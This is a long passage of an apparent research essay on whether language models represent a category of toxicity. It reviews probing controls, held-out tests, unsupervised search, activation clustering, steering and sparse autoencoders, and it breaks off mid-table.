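Language models learn to predict human writing, and toxicity affects what people write next. After a hostile comment, a thread may contain angry replies, a moderator's warning or an apology. Most of these depend much more on the comment's hostility than on its exact wording. A model that computed one summary of hostility could use it for many predictions.

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this idea. It holds that most human concepts summarise whatever information about one part of the world is relevant to distant parts, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same concepts. A standard example is the temperature of a gas, which lets us make many predictions without tracking the molecules. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a reason to expect this convergence. A system that has to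 predict some observations from others, but can carry only limited information between them, will often represent the smallest variable that connects them. The paper proves conditions under which such variables translate from one agent's concepts to another's, but it argues only intuitively that systems will tend to represent them.

Toxicity is a less promising candidate than temperature. A commenter on the online post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that a human concept is recoverable in this way only if it depends mainly on the thing it describes. That seems more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which also depends on human instincts and history, and toxicity is closer to justice. But the same commenter adds that an unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict what they do. Platforms remove comments under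 toxicity rules and people argue about those decisions online, so learning the category could help a model predict text even if the category is arbitrary. This supports the model having a category for what people would call toxic at least as much as one that matches toxicity exactly.

A reply in that discussion makes the stronger claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with no two arbitrarily close together. If this were true of toxicity, an imprecise contrast set could still pick out the right category as long as it came close enough. But raters who all use the word "toxic" draw its boundary in different places, which suggests that close variants of the concept are common.

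Researchers have also looked for convergence by comparing models with each other. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", models become more alike internally as they grow because they approximate the same reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score as more similar just because of their size. After they corrected for this, the overall similarity largely disappeared, but models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the overall similarity, so it remains unclear whether that similarity is real. Even if models do agree, this would not show that their shared category is the one people call toxicity. Landau and Keren point out that two systems can have the same internal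 structure, and we still could not tell from that structure what either one represents.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, another online post, attributes shared abstractions almost entirely to similarities between the systems that share them. This would undermine the general hypothesis, but it wouldn't rule out a match here, because language models are similar to people in one relevant way, having learned from what people wrote.

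### Reasons to expect a mismatch

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines sort the world into different concepts. They expect even the concepts that the two seem to share to differ when examined closely. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A toxicity direction could likewise have its own name until someone had checked how far its concept overlaps with the human one.

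They also worry about confirmation bias, because researchers who want to find human concepts in a model are likely to accept a rough resemblance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches that differ on this point. One can propose a concept and look for the part of the model that corresponds to it, or divide the model into parts and then work out what each part does. A toxic/non-toxic contrast set takes the first approach, so it can't reveal a category the experimenter didn't think of.

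The best evidence for unfamiliar machine concepts comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study that extracted new concepts, ones players had no words for, from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. But AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, whereas a language model learns from text full of human distinctions. The study shows that unnamed concepts are possible, but it is weak evidence that a language model's category of abuse is one of them.

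A more direct reason to doubt that a model has its own category of toxicity is that it may rely on shortcuts. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A model could similarly recognise toxicity by profanity. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) adds that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and that simple classification tasks don't require abstract concepts when shortcuts are enough. This argument is stronger for a classifier trained on toxicity labels than for a general language model, which also has to predict how conversations continue after polite threats and friendly swearing.

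Hewitt and colleagues don't expect larger models to solve the problem. They accept that models have come closer to human understanding, but argue that models with superhuman abilities will move away from it. Such a model might draw finer distinctions than the toxicity label does, for instance between abuse that ends a conversation and abuse that starts a long quarrel. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts. A model could therefore have a category close to toxicity and several others that separate the same contrast set equally well.

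### Whether the question has a yes-or-no answer

Calling a comment "toxic" both describes and condemns it. Philosophers use the term "thick" for concepts that combine description and evaluation, such as "cruel" and "courageous". They disagree about whether the two can be separated. If they can, researchers could look in a model for the descriptive part of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and leave the condemnation to people.

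John McDowell argued against separating what a word like "cruel" describes from the condemnation it expresses. The things people call cruel may have nothing in common except that people with a certain outlook condemn them, so someone who couldn't understand that outlook would not know how to apply the word to new cases. If toxicity is like this, no list of insults and threats will cover every case, and a model that applied the word as people do would have to track what people condemn. It wouldn't have to condemn anything itself, just as an atheist can learn which remarks believers would call blasphemous without thinking any of them wrong.

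A model can have its own category of toxicity without behaving well. Yetman's map is still a map of Toronto even if someone holds it upside down and reliably gets lost. Similarly, one model could use a toxicity state to avoid abusive text and another could use it to write such text on request, and both would represent toxicity.

Some versions of the question may have no answer. Harding allows that it can be indeterminate which of two properties a state represents if they are so closely correlated in the training data that no experiment can change one without the other. Disagreement between people is a separate problem. When raters inside and outside a group give the same posts opposite labels, as in *ModelCitizens*, no category could match both sets. Even if "Does the model have a category of toxicity?" has no definite answer, narrower questions can have one, such as whether a state matches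 a particular group's judgements on a particular range of texts, and whether the model's responses follow the state when the state is wrong.

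## What follows when toxicity can be read from activations

The easiest of these narrower questions to test is whether a model's activations carry information about a toxicity label. A probe that predicts the label accurately does not by itself show that the model has the category, because the probe can also succeed by fitting a small number of texts, detecting which website they came from, or relying on particular words. Researchers have a control for each of these explanations, but some controls rule out less than people have assumed.

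### Why training accuracy can mean nothing

For activations with $d$ numbers, a linear probe has $d+1$ quantities to adjust: one weight per number, plus a constant. Suppose we want an output of exactly +1 for every toxic text and −1 for every other text. Each text $x_i$ with label $y_i$ gives one equation,

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i$$

so $n$ texts give $n$ equations with $d+1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points are in general position (in a plane, for example, no three lie on one line), the equations never conflict, and there is a solution for every possible labelling.

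In a plane, a straight line can separate two labels however they are assigned to up to three points, provided three points don't lie in a line, since it can cut off any corner of a triangle from the other two. A straight line can't separate the labels on the four corners of a square if each diagonal pair shares a label and the two pairs have different labels.

When 48 texts are each represented by 4,096 numbers, a linear classifier can reproduce without error any of the $2^{48}$ (about 281 trillion) ways to label them as toxic or non-toxic. An accuracy of 100% on the training texts is therefore no evidence about toxicity or the model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used the same number of texts and values per text to study political prompts, and shuffled labels also gave 100% accuracy.

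The problem shrinks slowly as the collection grows. For $n$ texts in general position, each represented by $d$ numbers, a linear classifier can fit half of all labellings when $n = 2(d+1)$. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so the halfway point is 4,610 texts, and a linear classifier could fit almost any labelling of the 4,000 comments that Makarov used. The difference of means is less flexible, because it doesn't adjust its weights to correct mistakes. But each text still pulls its own group's average towards itself, which inflates the training score when the groups are small.

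### Shuffled labels, control tasks and unrelated topics

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it on new texts. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this with probes that predict correctness in medical question answering. It measured them by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The probes reached 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled labels. But at the best layer, one shuffled probe reached 0.622, because with many layers, one will do well by luck. Researchers who report the best layer for real labels should compare it with the best layer for shuffled labels.

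The shuffled-label control doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that its probe reads correctness and not "spurious structure". Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including confounds. In the two-number model, the direction that gave more weight to profanity than to hostility was right 85% of the time, and with shuffled labels its accuracy would drop to about 50%. The control rules out the explanation that the probe can fit anything, but not the explanation that it relies on a confound such as profanity.

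Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder comparison. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 and used it in every sentence. A probe that memorises words can carry these labels over to new sentences, which it can't do with shuffled labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

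| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good at grammar, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the comparison assumes random labels can't be encoded in the activations. If an activation identifies the word, a probe can easily look up any label assigned to that word, so a high score on random labels may reflect how much information the activations contain rather than an overly flexible probe.

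Toxicity labels apply to whole comments, so the control needs adapting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version that would work here. Its probes read a model's state at different points in its step-by-step reasoning, and a probe could have done well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For toxicity, one could shuffle labels among comments that contain the same swearword. A probe that detected only swearwords would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

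Probes may also be able to separate texts on any two topics, in which case their success with toxic text isn't special. Frank trained probes on food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music, and all reached 100% accuracy. But each topic had only eight prompts, and accuracy was measured on the training prompts, so the arithmetic above guarantees the result. The comparison would be informative on new texts. If a food/technology probe and a toxicity probe both classify 95% of new texts correctly, that accuracy gives no reason to think the model represents toxicity in a special way.

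### New texts

Testing on new texts can show that the probe hasn't just memorised its training set. The probe could still be relying on cues that the old and new texts share, so it matters where the new texts come from.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. This task is close to detecting toxicity but not the same, since a polite request for bomb-making instructions is malicious but not toxic. The probes were over 98% accurate on new texts from the collections used in training. The researchers then trained probes on one collection of malicious requests and tested them on two others, where the probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests.

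These figures do not establish that the probe learned nothing general. Every text in the two test collections was malicious, so 0% means that the probe classified everything as benign. This could also happen if all scores in the new collection were lower but malicious requests still scored above comparable benign ones. Moving the threshold would then correct many of the errors.

The same study's controlled experiments are better evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious requests while keeping the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had correctly classified nearly all of the originals, but they flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to remove the instruction-like phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes also reacted to trigger words,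 flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, usually scoring above 95%.

However, the same models classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests correctly when the researchers asked them directly. The probes' failure is therefore not evidence that the models lacked a category of harmful requests. A probe finds whatever separates its training texts most easily, which may differ from what the model uses to answer.

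Collections also differ in format, length and subject, and a probe can use these differences to tell which collection a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts. Many contained only one kind, so a probe could infer the label from the collection. A separate classifier identified the collection 96.6% of the time. When Fomin tested on each collection after leaving it out of training, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and the drop across four models was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Collections that mixed both kinds of prompt also showed a gap. A toxicity contrast set with insults from 4chan and harmless text from Wikipedia would have the same problem. Makarov took both groups from Jigsaw, which avoids the most obvious form of it.

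An AUROC of 0.912 is still far above chance. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) found that probes transferred between sources with an AUROC of 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.96 for a Qwen model, but only 0.74 for a Gemma model. Adding an instruction to classify the input as "malicious" or "benign" raised Gemma's figure to 0.93. In wider tests on Llama and Gemma, an instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with neither letter explained, improved the ranking about as much. This result is useful for the question of labels because it shows that naming the concept added almost nothing to how well the probe ranked the texts. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness.

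### Leaving out one kind of toxicity

A harder test is to train the probe on insults and identity attacks, then check whether it detects threats. Success would rule out the explanation that the probe has learned separate cues for each kind of toxicity. The test works best if the threats also come from a source absent from the training data, since otherwise the probe may be detecting the source.

If profanity is equally common among the insults, identity attacks and threats in the invented contrast set from the six-model comparison, the set shows what the test can and can't detect. The table shows how accurately a difference of means classifies new texts, half of them toxic, for three of the models.

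| Test | One general category | Profanity only | Three unconnected categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled training labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New texts of the same kinds | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Threats, after training without threats | 100% | 85% | 50% |

The model with three unconnected categories fails only when threats are missing from training. Its threat vector is at right angles to the other two, so a direction trained without threats gives them the same score as harmless text. The profanity model does as well on threats as on anything else, because leaving out a category can't expose a confound that all the categories share.

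*DAPI* (2025) trained probes to sort toxic sentences by kind, including insults, identity hate, obscenity and threats, and reached 76% accuracy. Activations therefore distinguish the kinds to some extent, but this is compatible with either one general category or several separate ones. If a probe trained on some kinds also detected another, that would be better evidence of a general category. Frank's probes for political prompts passed a similar test, which left one topic out of training at a time.

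### Searching without labels

All these probes start from somebody's labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that trains a probe without them, called contrast-consistent search. It was meant to find what a model takes to be true. The experimenter writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records an activation for each version, $x^+$ and $x^-$. Rescaling the two groups separately removes most of the obvious difference that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe then gives each version a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

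$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Trying this with "Is this comment toxic?" might not find the model's own answer. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the objective doesn't single out knowledge. The proof applies to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the comment is toxic, contains profanity, or mentions a dog. If $h=1$ when a question has the property and $h=0$ when it doesn't, a probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1-h$ for the "No" version has a loss of exactly zero.

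The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes then predicted the added word perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. K-means and principal components, which don't use the consistency objective, also picked up the added word. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Similarly, if a thread includes a moderator's comment, a search for toxicity could pick up the moderator's opinion instead.

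The difficulty described in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is that rescaling removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. Labels at least specify which difference the probe should detect.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) comes closer to toxicity by applying contrast-consistent search to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Other pairs differ only by the word "not". The researchers measured the probe's accuracy and whether its answers were coherent, for example whether it avoided accepting both statements in a pair. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated harmful from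 safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models.

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the coherence measures much more than rewording the pairs did. The word "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so the probe could not have separated them just by detecting that word. This is decent evidence that the probe responded to what negation does to a statement. But the study used the same training objective, so Farquhar and colleagues' proof still applies. The harmful statement about women is also false, so a probe for truth could separate such pairs without any category of harm. A better test would include statements that are both true and threatening, such as "I know which school your daughter goes to".

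### How good the detectors are

With labels, even the simplest method detects many concepts well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, using 144 training texts per concept. The test texts included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. The difference of means had the highest average AUROC, 0.942, though a linear probe's 0.940 was not significantly different. The first principal component averaged 0.652.

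Counting words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. The concepts came from a list skewed towards individual words, which favours word counts. Every method may also have benefited from GPT-4o-mini writing the positive examples while Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. But the gap between the difference of means and word counts widened when only about 1% of the texts were positive examples. The F1 score for the difference of means fell from just over 0.9 to between 0.71 and 0.79, while the score for word counts fell from about 0.88 to between 0.52 and 0.56. Since toxic comments are also a small minority in real discussions, the balanced test probably understates the advantage of using activations and overstates how well either method would work.

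*Structured but Silent* (2026) gives clearer evidence that activations contain information that word counts miss. Its probes predicted, on three scales, what capabilities a user's request would call for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for word counts. The probes' accuracy was 94% on ordinary requests, so misleading wording still reduced it a lot.

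The method for turning token scores into a verdict on a whole text also matters. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of tokens inside passages that expressed a concept with those of tokens from texts without it. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, and only extremely high scores reliably indicated the concept. Their method therefore flags a text if at least one token scores above a high threshold. On one sarcasm dataset, it achieved an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a dataset labelled for emotions, it achieved 0.46, compared with 0.37 for the best alternative, which was to score a randomly chosen token.

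The study did not cover toxicity, but a similar pattern seems likely for a long, friendly comment with one threat in it. Averaging the activations, as Makarov did in one version, would dilute the threat. But even a reliable tail could contain only swearwords.

### What good held-out accuracy establishes

Good accuracy on new texts shows that the label can be decoded from the activations, and it sets a minimum on how much information they carry about the label. If half the texts are toxic and a probe classifies 85% of new ones correctly, the activations remove at least 39% of the uncertainty about the label. The true figure may be much higher, because another probe might do better.

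The text contains at least as much information about toxicity as the activations do, since the model computes the activations from the text. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract this information at a particular layer. This is a finding about the model if the probe clearly outperforms word counts, because the model must then have combined words in a way that makes the label easier to read. If word counts do equally well, the activations may only be preserving the vocabulary.

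The finding that toxicity can be read from activations applies only to the kinds of text tested, such as Jigsaw comments. If a classifier trained on insults from one source also accurately detects threats from an unfamiliar forum, that supports the claim that different kinds of toxic text have something in common in the activations. This result would satisfy Harding's information criterion for those texts, but not the separate criterion that the model uses the information.

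## What the clusters contain when they are examined without the label

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't group texts by toxicity. Researchers look for the model's own groupings by clustering activations and then examining what each cluster contains. It matters a lot whether they use the labels before clustering or only afterwards.

### Clustered steering and the averaging identity

Makarov clustered the toxic and non-toxic comments separately to study CHaRS, a steering method that assumes a concept can occupy several regions of activation space. For example, insults and threats might be in different regions, and a single steering direction would push both the same way. CHaRS pairs the toxic clusters with the non-toxic ones so that it can push different regions differently.

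The pairing, or plan, specifies how much of each toxic cluster goes to each non-toxic cluster. The amounts leaving a toxic cluster must add up to its share of the toxic activations, and the amounts reaching a non-toxic cluster must add up to its share of the non-toxic ones. A toxic cluster's displacement is the arrow from its centre to the average of its destinations.

Makarov proves that these displacements, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference of means. Suppose that toxic cluster $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the toxic activations and has its centre at $a_i$. Non-toxic cluster $j$ holds a share $q_j$ and has its centre at $b_j$, and the plan sends an amount $\pi_{ij}$ from $i$ to $j$. The displacement of cluster $i$ is

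$$D_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j \pi_{ij}\, b_j - a_i$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Multiply by $p_i$ and add up over the toxic clusters. This gives $\sum_i p_i D_i = \sum_i \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i$.
2. The last sum is the average of the whole toxic group, because weighting each centre by the size of its cluster counts every activation once.
3. In the double sum, each $b_j$ has a total weight of $\sum_i \pi_{ij}$. This equals $q_j$, since cluster $j$ receives exactly its share, so the double sum is the average of the whole non-toxic group.

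The weighted average is therefore the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean, which is the difference of means pointing away from toxicity.

The two-number model from earlier, in which hostility adds (1, 0) and profanity adds (0, 2), makes a convenient example. Its toxic group has a profane cluster (80%, centred at (1, 2)) and a polite one (20%, centred at (1, 0)). Its non-toxic group has a cluster of friendly swearing (10%, centred at (0, 2)) and a neutral one (90%, centred at (0, 0)). The non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean is (−1, −1.4). Here are two plans that obey the rules:

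| Destination of the polite cluster | Displacement of profane cluster | Displacement of polite cluster | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to neutral text | (−1, −1.75) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1.4) |
| Half to neutral text, half to friendly swearing | (−1, −2) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1.4) |

The second plan would make polite threats more profane, but the average is the same. Clustering can't remove a confound from this average, since profanity still contributes more than hostility. We also can't tell from the average whether the clusters are meaningful, because it would be the same even if someone had assigned the activations to clusters at random.

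When CHaRS steers a model, it moves each token along a mixture of the displacements, usually with more weight on nearby clusters. If the weights equal the cluster sizes, the token moves by the difference of means. The default settings in the published code produce nearly this result. Makarov compared CHaRS with adding the difference of means at every layer in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and fluency.

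Makarov then built a variant that can behave differently. It uses 32 clusters of individual tokens, and the nearest clusters have the most influence on each token. At strength 3, the variant left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. Out of 3,000 continuations, 26 instead of 50 scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Gemma, and 30 instead of 128 on Granite.

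A control experiment weakens the case that toxicity occupies several regions. Another map, built from the same clusters, pushed almost every token in the same direction and also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means did. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from a better single direction.

Two further toxicity classifiers confirmed the improvement on Granite, but only one confirmed it on Gemma. The other was trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech, and Makarov suggests that the improvement may depend largely on profanity and slurs.

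### Words in the token clusters

The contents of the clusters support that suggestion. Makarov divided about 30,000 tokens from toxic comments into 32 clusters and listed the words most typical of each. Most of the largest clusters contain function words (such as "the" and "of") and other frequent words. Profanity and slurs fill some of the clusters with the longest displacements, alongside junk such as long runs of one repeated symbol. Makarov concludes that a token's cluster depends mostly on what job the token does, and not on what the comment is about.

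A toxic comment consists mostly of ordinary words, so it makes sense that its words don't all cluster together. In "You are a worthless idiot", the words "you", "are" and "a" could just as easily begin a compliment. Their activations may reflect some of the surrounding text, but evidently not enough to group them with the rest of the comment.

A cluster of swearwords doesn't by itself show that the model has a toxicity category, because we would also expect such a cluster if the model grouped swearwords together regardless of how people used them. Makarov clustered the toxic comments separately, so we can't tell whether friendly swearing would have landed in the same cluster. One could find out by clustering toxic and non-toxic comments together and comparing the swearwords in abusive comments with those in praise.

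Makarov did not test whether toxic activations form distinct regions, and k-means alone can't show whether they do, because it returns 32 clusters when set to find 32, even if the activations form one continuous cloud. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used a method that finds dense regions and can leave tokens unassigned. They applied it without labels to 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several models. The median share of tokens that belonged to any cluster was only 45%, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones.

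After the clustering, a language model described the clusters using human categories. It classified 45% of the clusters in Llama-3.1-8B and 53% of those in Qwen3-8B as purely syntactic, meaning that they reflected grammar and not meaning. The study used encyclopedia articles, which contain few insults, so it can't show whether there is a toxicity cluster. It does suggest that k-means assigns many tokens to clusters they don't clearly belong to.

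### Matching clusters to human categories

Latent concept analysis is a more systematic way to cluster activations before applying labels. Researchers record the activation of each word in many contexts and start with every activation in its own cluster. They repeatedly merge clusters, keeping the spread within each one as small as possible, until a fixed number remain. They then check whether the clusters fit human categories.

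In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues studied seven models from the generation of BERT, which Google released in 2018. They made 1,000 clusters per layer from news text and counted a match when a cluster and a category overlapped by at least 90%. The share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. The categories covered spelling, grammar and word meaning, but not toxicity.

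These rates depend on which categories the researchers included. Shared strings of letters accounted for up to 48% of the clusters in one model. Such matches were most common in the multilingual models, which split words into small pieces, so XLM-RoBERTa's high rate doesn't mean that it groups words by meaning more than the other models do. The researchers also found some meaningful clusters that matched no category on their list because they combined several properties.

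In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to toxicity. They trained three models to classify Jigsaw comments as toxic or non-toxic, then divided the activations in each layer into 600 clusters. They gave each word its comment's label. A cluster counted as toxic if more than 90% of its members came from toxic comments, non-toxic if more than 90% came from non-toxic ones, and mixed otherwise.

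| Model | Layer | Toxic clusters | Non-toxic clusters | Mixed clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Input | 30 | 15 | 555 |
| BERT | Last | 155 | 374 | 71 |
| RoBERTa | Input | 15 | 22 | 563 |
| RoBERTa | Last | 92 | 502 | 6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Input | 16 | 19 | 565 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Last | 129 | 449 | 22 |

At the input, an activation mostly reflects the word itself, and a word like "the" occurs in both toxic and non-toxic comments. By the last layer, even the activations for ordinary words carry information about the whole comment. The change can be abrupt, as in RoBERTa, which had 79 single-label clusters in layer 6 and 455 in layer 7.

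In the last layer, between 88% and 99% of the clusters matched one of the labels, but the models had just been fine-tuned (trained further) to separate those labels. Fine-tuning can create a category that the original model lacked. If the researchers had fine-tuned the same models to recognise comments about football, the last layers would presumably have separated those comments from all others.

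The category that fine-tuning produces can also include biases from the training data. RoBERTa classified one friendly comment with religious terms as toxic, and the corresponding cluster contained insults and slurs. Yu and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. This resembles the problem with identity words in Jigsaw's early classifiers.

Yu and colleagues also studied Llama-2-chat, which is a better test for our question because it did not have this fine-tuning. They prompted it to classify the comments and clustered only the activation of each prompt's last token. They report that 83% of the clusters in the last layer had a single label, but their counts of 69 non-toxic, 21 toxic and 109 mixed clusters give 45%. Even this figure may overstate how much the model groups comments by toxicity on its own, because the prompt specified which category to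 look for.

The same experiment shows a weakness in the 90% rule. At Llama's input layer, 192 of 193 clusters had a single label, although the model had not yet processed anything. This is probably because every prompt ended with the same token, so the activations were identical and the algorithm had no basis for grouping them. It could then have put 192 comments in clusters of their own, which automatically have one label, and the remaining comments in a single mixed cluster.

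Unequal group sizes can also produce matches by chance. In the full Jigsaw collection, about 90% of comments are non-toxic, so a large random cluster has roughly an even chance of qualifying as non-toxic. Researchers could correct for both problems by comparing the match rate with that of random clusters of the same sizes. The fine-tuned models' results don't seem to be due to chance, since hardly any of their early clusters had a single label.

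### Whether kinds of toxicity share a direction

If toxicity is a single general category, insults, threats and identity attacks should give similar directions. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In GPT-2 Large, whose activations have 1,280 numbers, two random directions usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

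*DAPI* measured the similarity between probes for different kinds of toxicity in that model. It was 0.76 for insults and obscenity, 0.44 for insults and identity hate, 0.25 for insults and threats, and lowest, at 0.15, for threats and the category of toxic comments with no specific label. All the pairs overlapped to some degree, but most were far from sharing one direction.

These figures depend on the labels as well as on the model. A Jigsaw comment can be labeled both an insult and obscene, so the two probes probably resemble each other partly because they learned from many of the same comments. The words closest to the identity hate probe's direction included "gays", "homosexuals" and "Jews", which are names of groups, not attacks on them.

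The researchers then added a training penalty for similarity between the probes. The similarity between the insult and threat probes fell from 0.25 to 0.02, but accuracy at telling the categories apart fell only from 76% to 75%. Very different angles can produce almost the same classifications, so the angle between two probes is weak evidence about whether the model represents insults and threats as one category.

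Duan and colleagues found that directions from a single contrast set can also differ from layer to layer in GPT-2, and their results for Qwen3-0.6B were similar. Layers 20 and 21 gave nearly identical directions, but other layers gave quite different ones. Qwen3's directions from layers 21 and 22 translated mostly into swearwords, while the one from layer 27 translated into "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic".

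Duan and colleagues argue that the layers nevertheless share a set of toxic directions. Their evidence is that adding 100 times the direction from a middle layer of Qwen3 to average activations from its first and last layers changed the corresponding words from harmless ones to swearwords. However, the translation into words is linear, so the result for $h + 100d$ is the result for $h$ plus 100 times the result for $d$. If $d$ translates into swearwords, a large enough multiple will produce swearwords from any activation. The experiment therefore can't show that the first and last layers use this direction.

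In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions across 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, saved during its training. They compared seven kinds of harmful request, including hate speech, violence and privacy violations, with one set of harmless requests, giving one direction for each kind. The seven directions were related throughout training but never merged. Those for privacy violations and hate speech stayed furthest from the direction for harm in general.

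The directions separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even at the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Differences in wording between the two groups were enough to produce this result. When a language model reworded the test requests, the AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 early in training but recovered later. This recovery suggests that the model learned something beyond vocabulary. But much of the relationship between the seven directions was present from the start, so it probably reflects the datasets more than a category the model had developed.

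Using the same comparison group for every direction also makes the directions look alike. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, violence and harmless requests are equally far from each other, forming an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two are then 60 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, which is substantial, even though hate speech is no closer to violence than to harmless requests. The test described earlier, which checks whether a direction built from some kinds of toxicity can detect another kind, does not rely on angles.

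### Sparse autoencoders

All these directions depend on someone deciding beforehand which texts to compare. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring components of activations in a large collection of unlabelled text. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation $h$ from a long list of features, most of which have the value zero for any given token:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

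Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, which can't be negative, $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $b$ is a constant. Training chooses the directions, together with a rule for computing the values from $h$. A common version of the method minimises

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features or large values. Neither term refers to toxicity. The network learns a toxicity feature only if that feature reduces the total penalty, so it may not learn one even if the model has a general category of toxicity.

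To see why, suppose a model adds the same vector $g$ to the activation for every toxic text. It also adds $s_1$ if the text is an insult or $s_2$ if it is a threat. All three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An insult therefore contributes $g + s_1$ and a threat contributes $g + s_2$. Two sets of features can rebuild these activations perfectly:

| Features available | Values needed for an insult | Penalty |
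|---|---|---|
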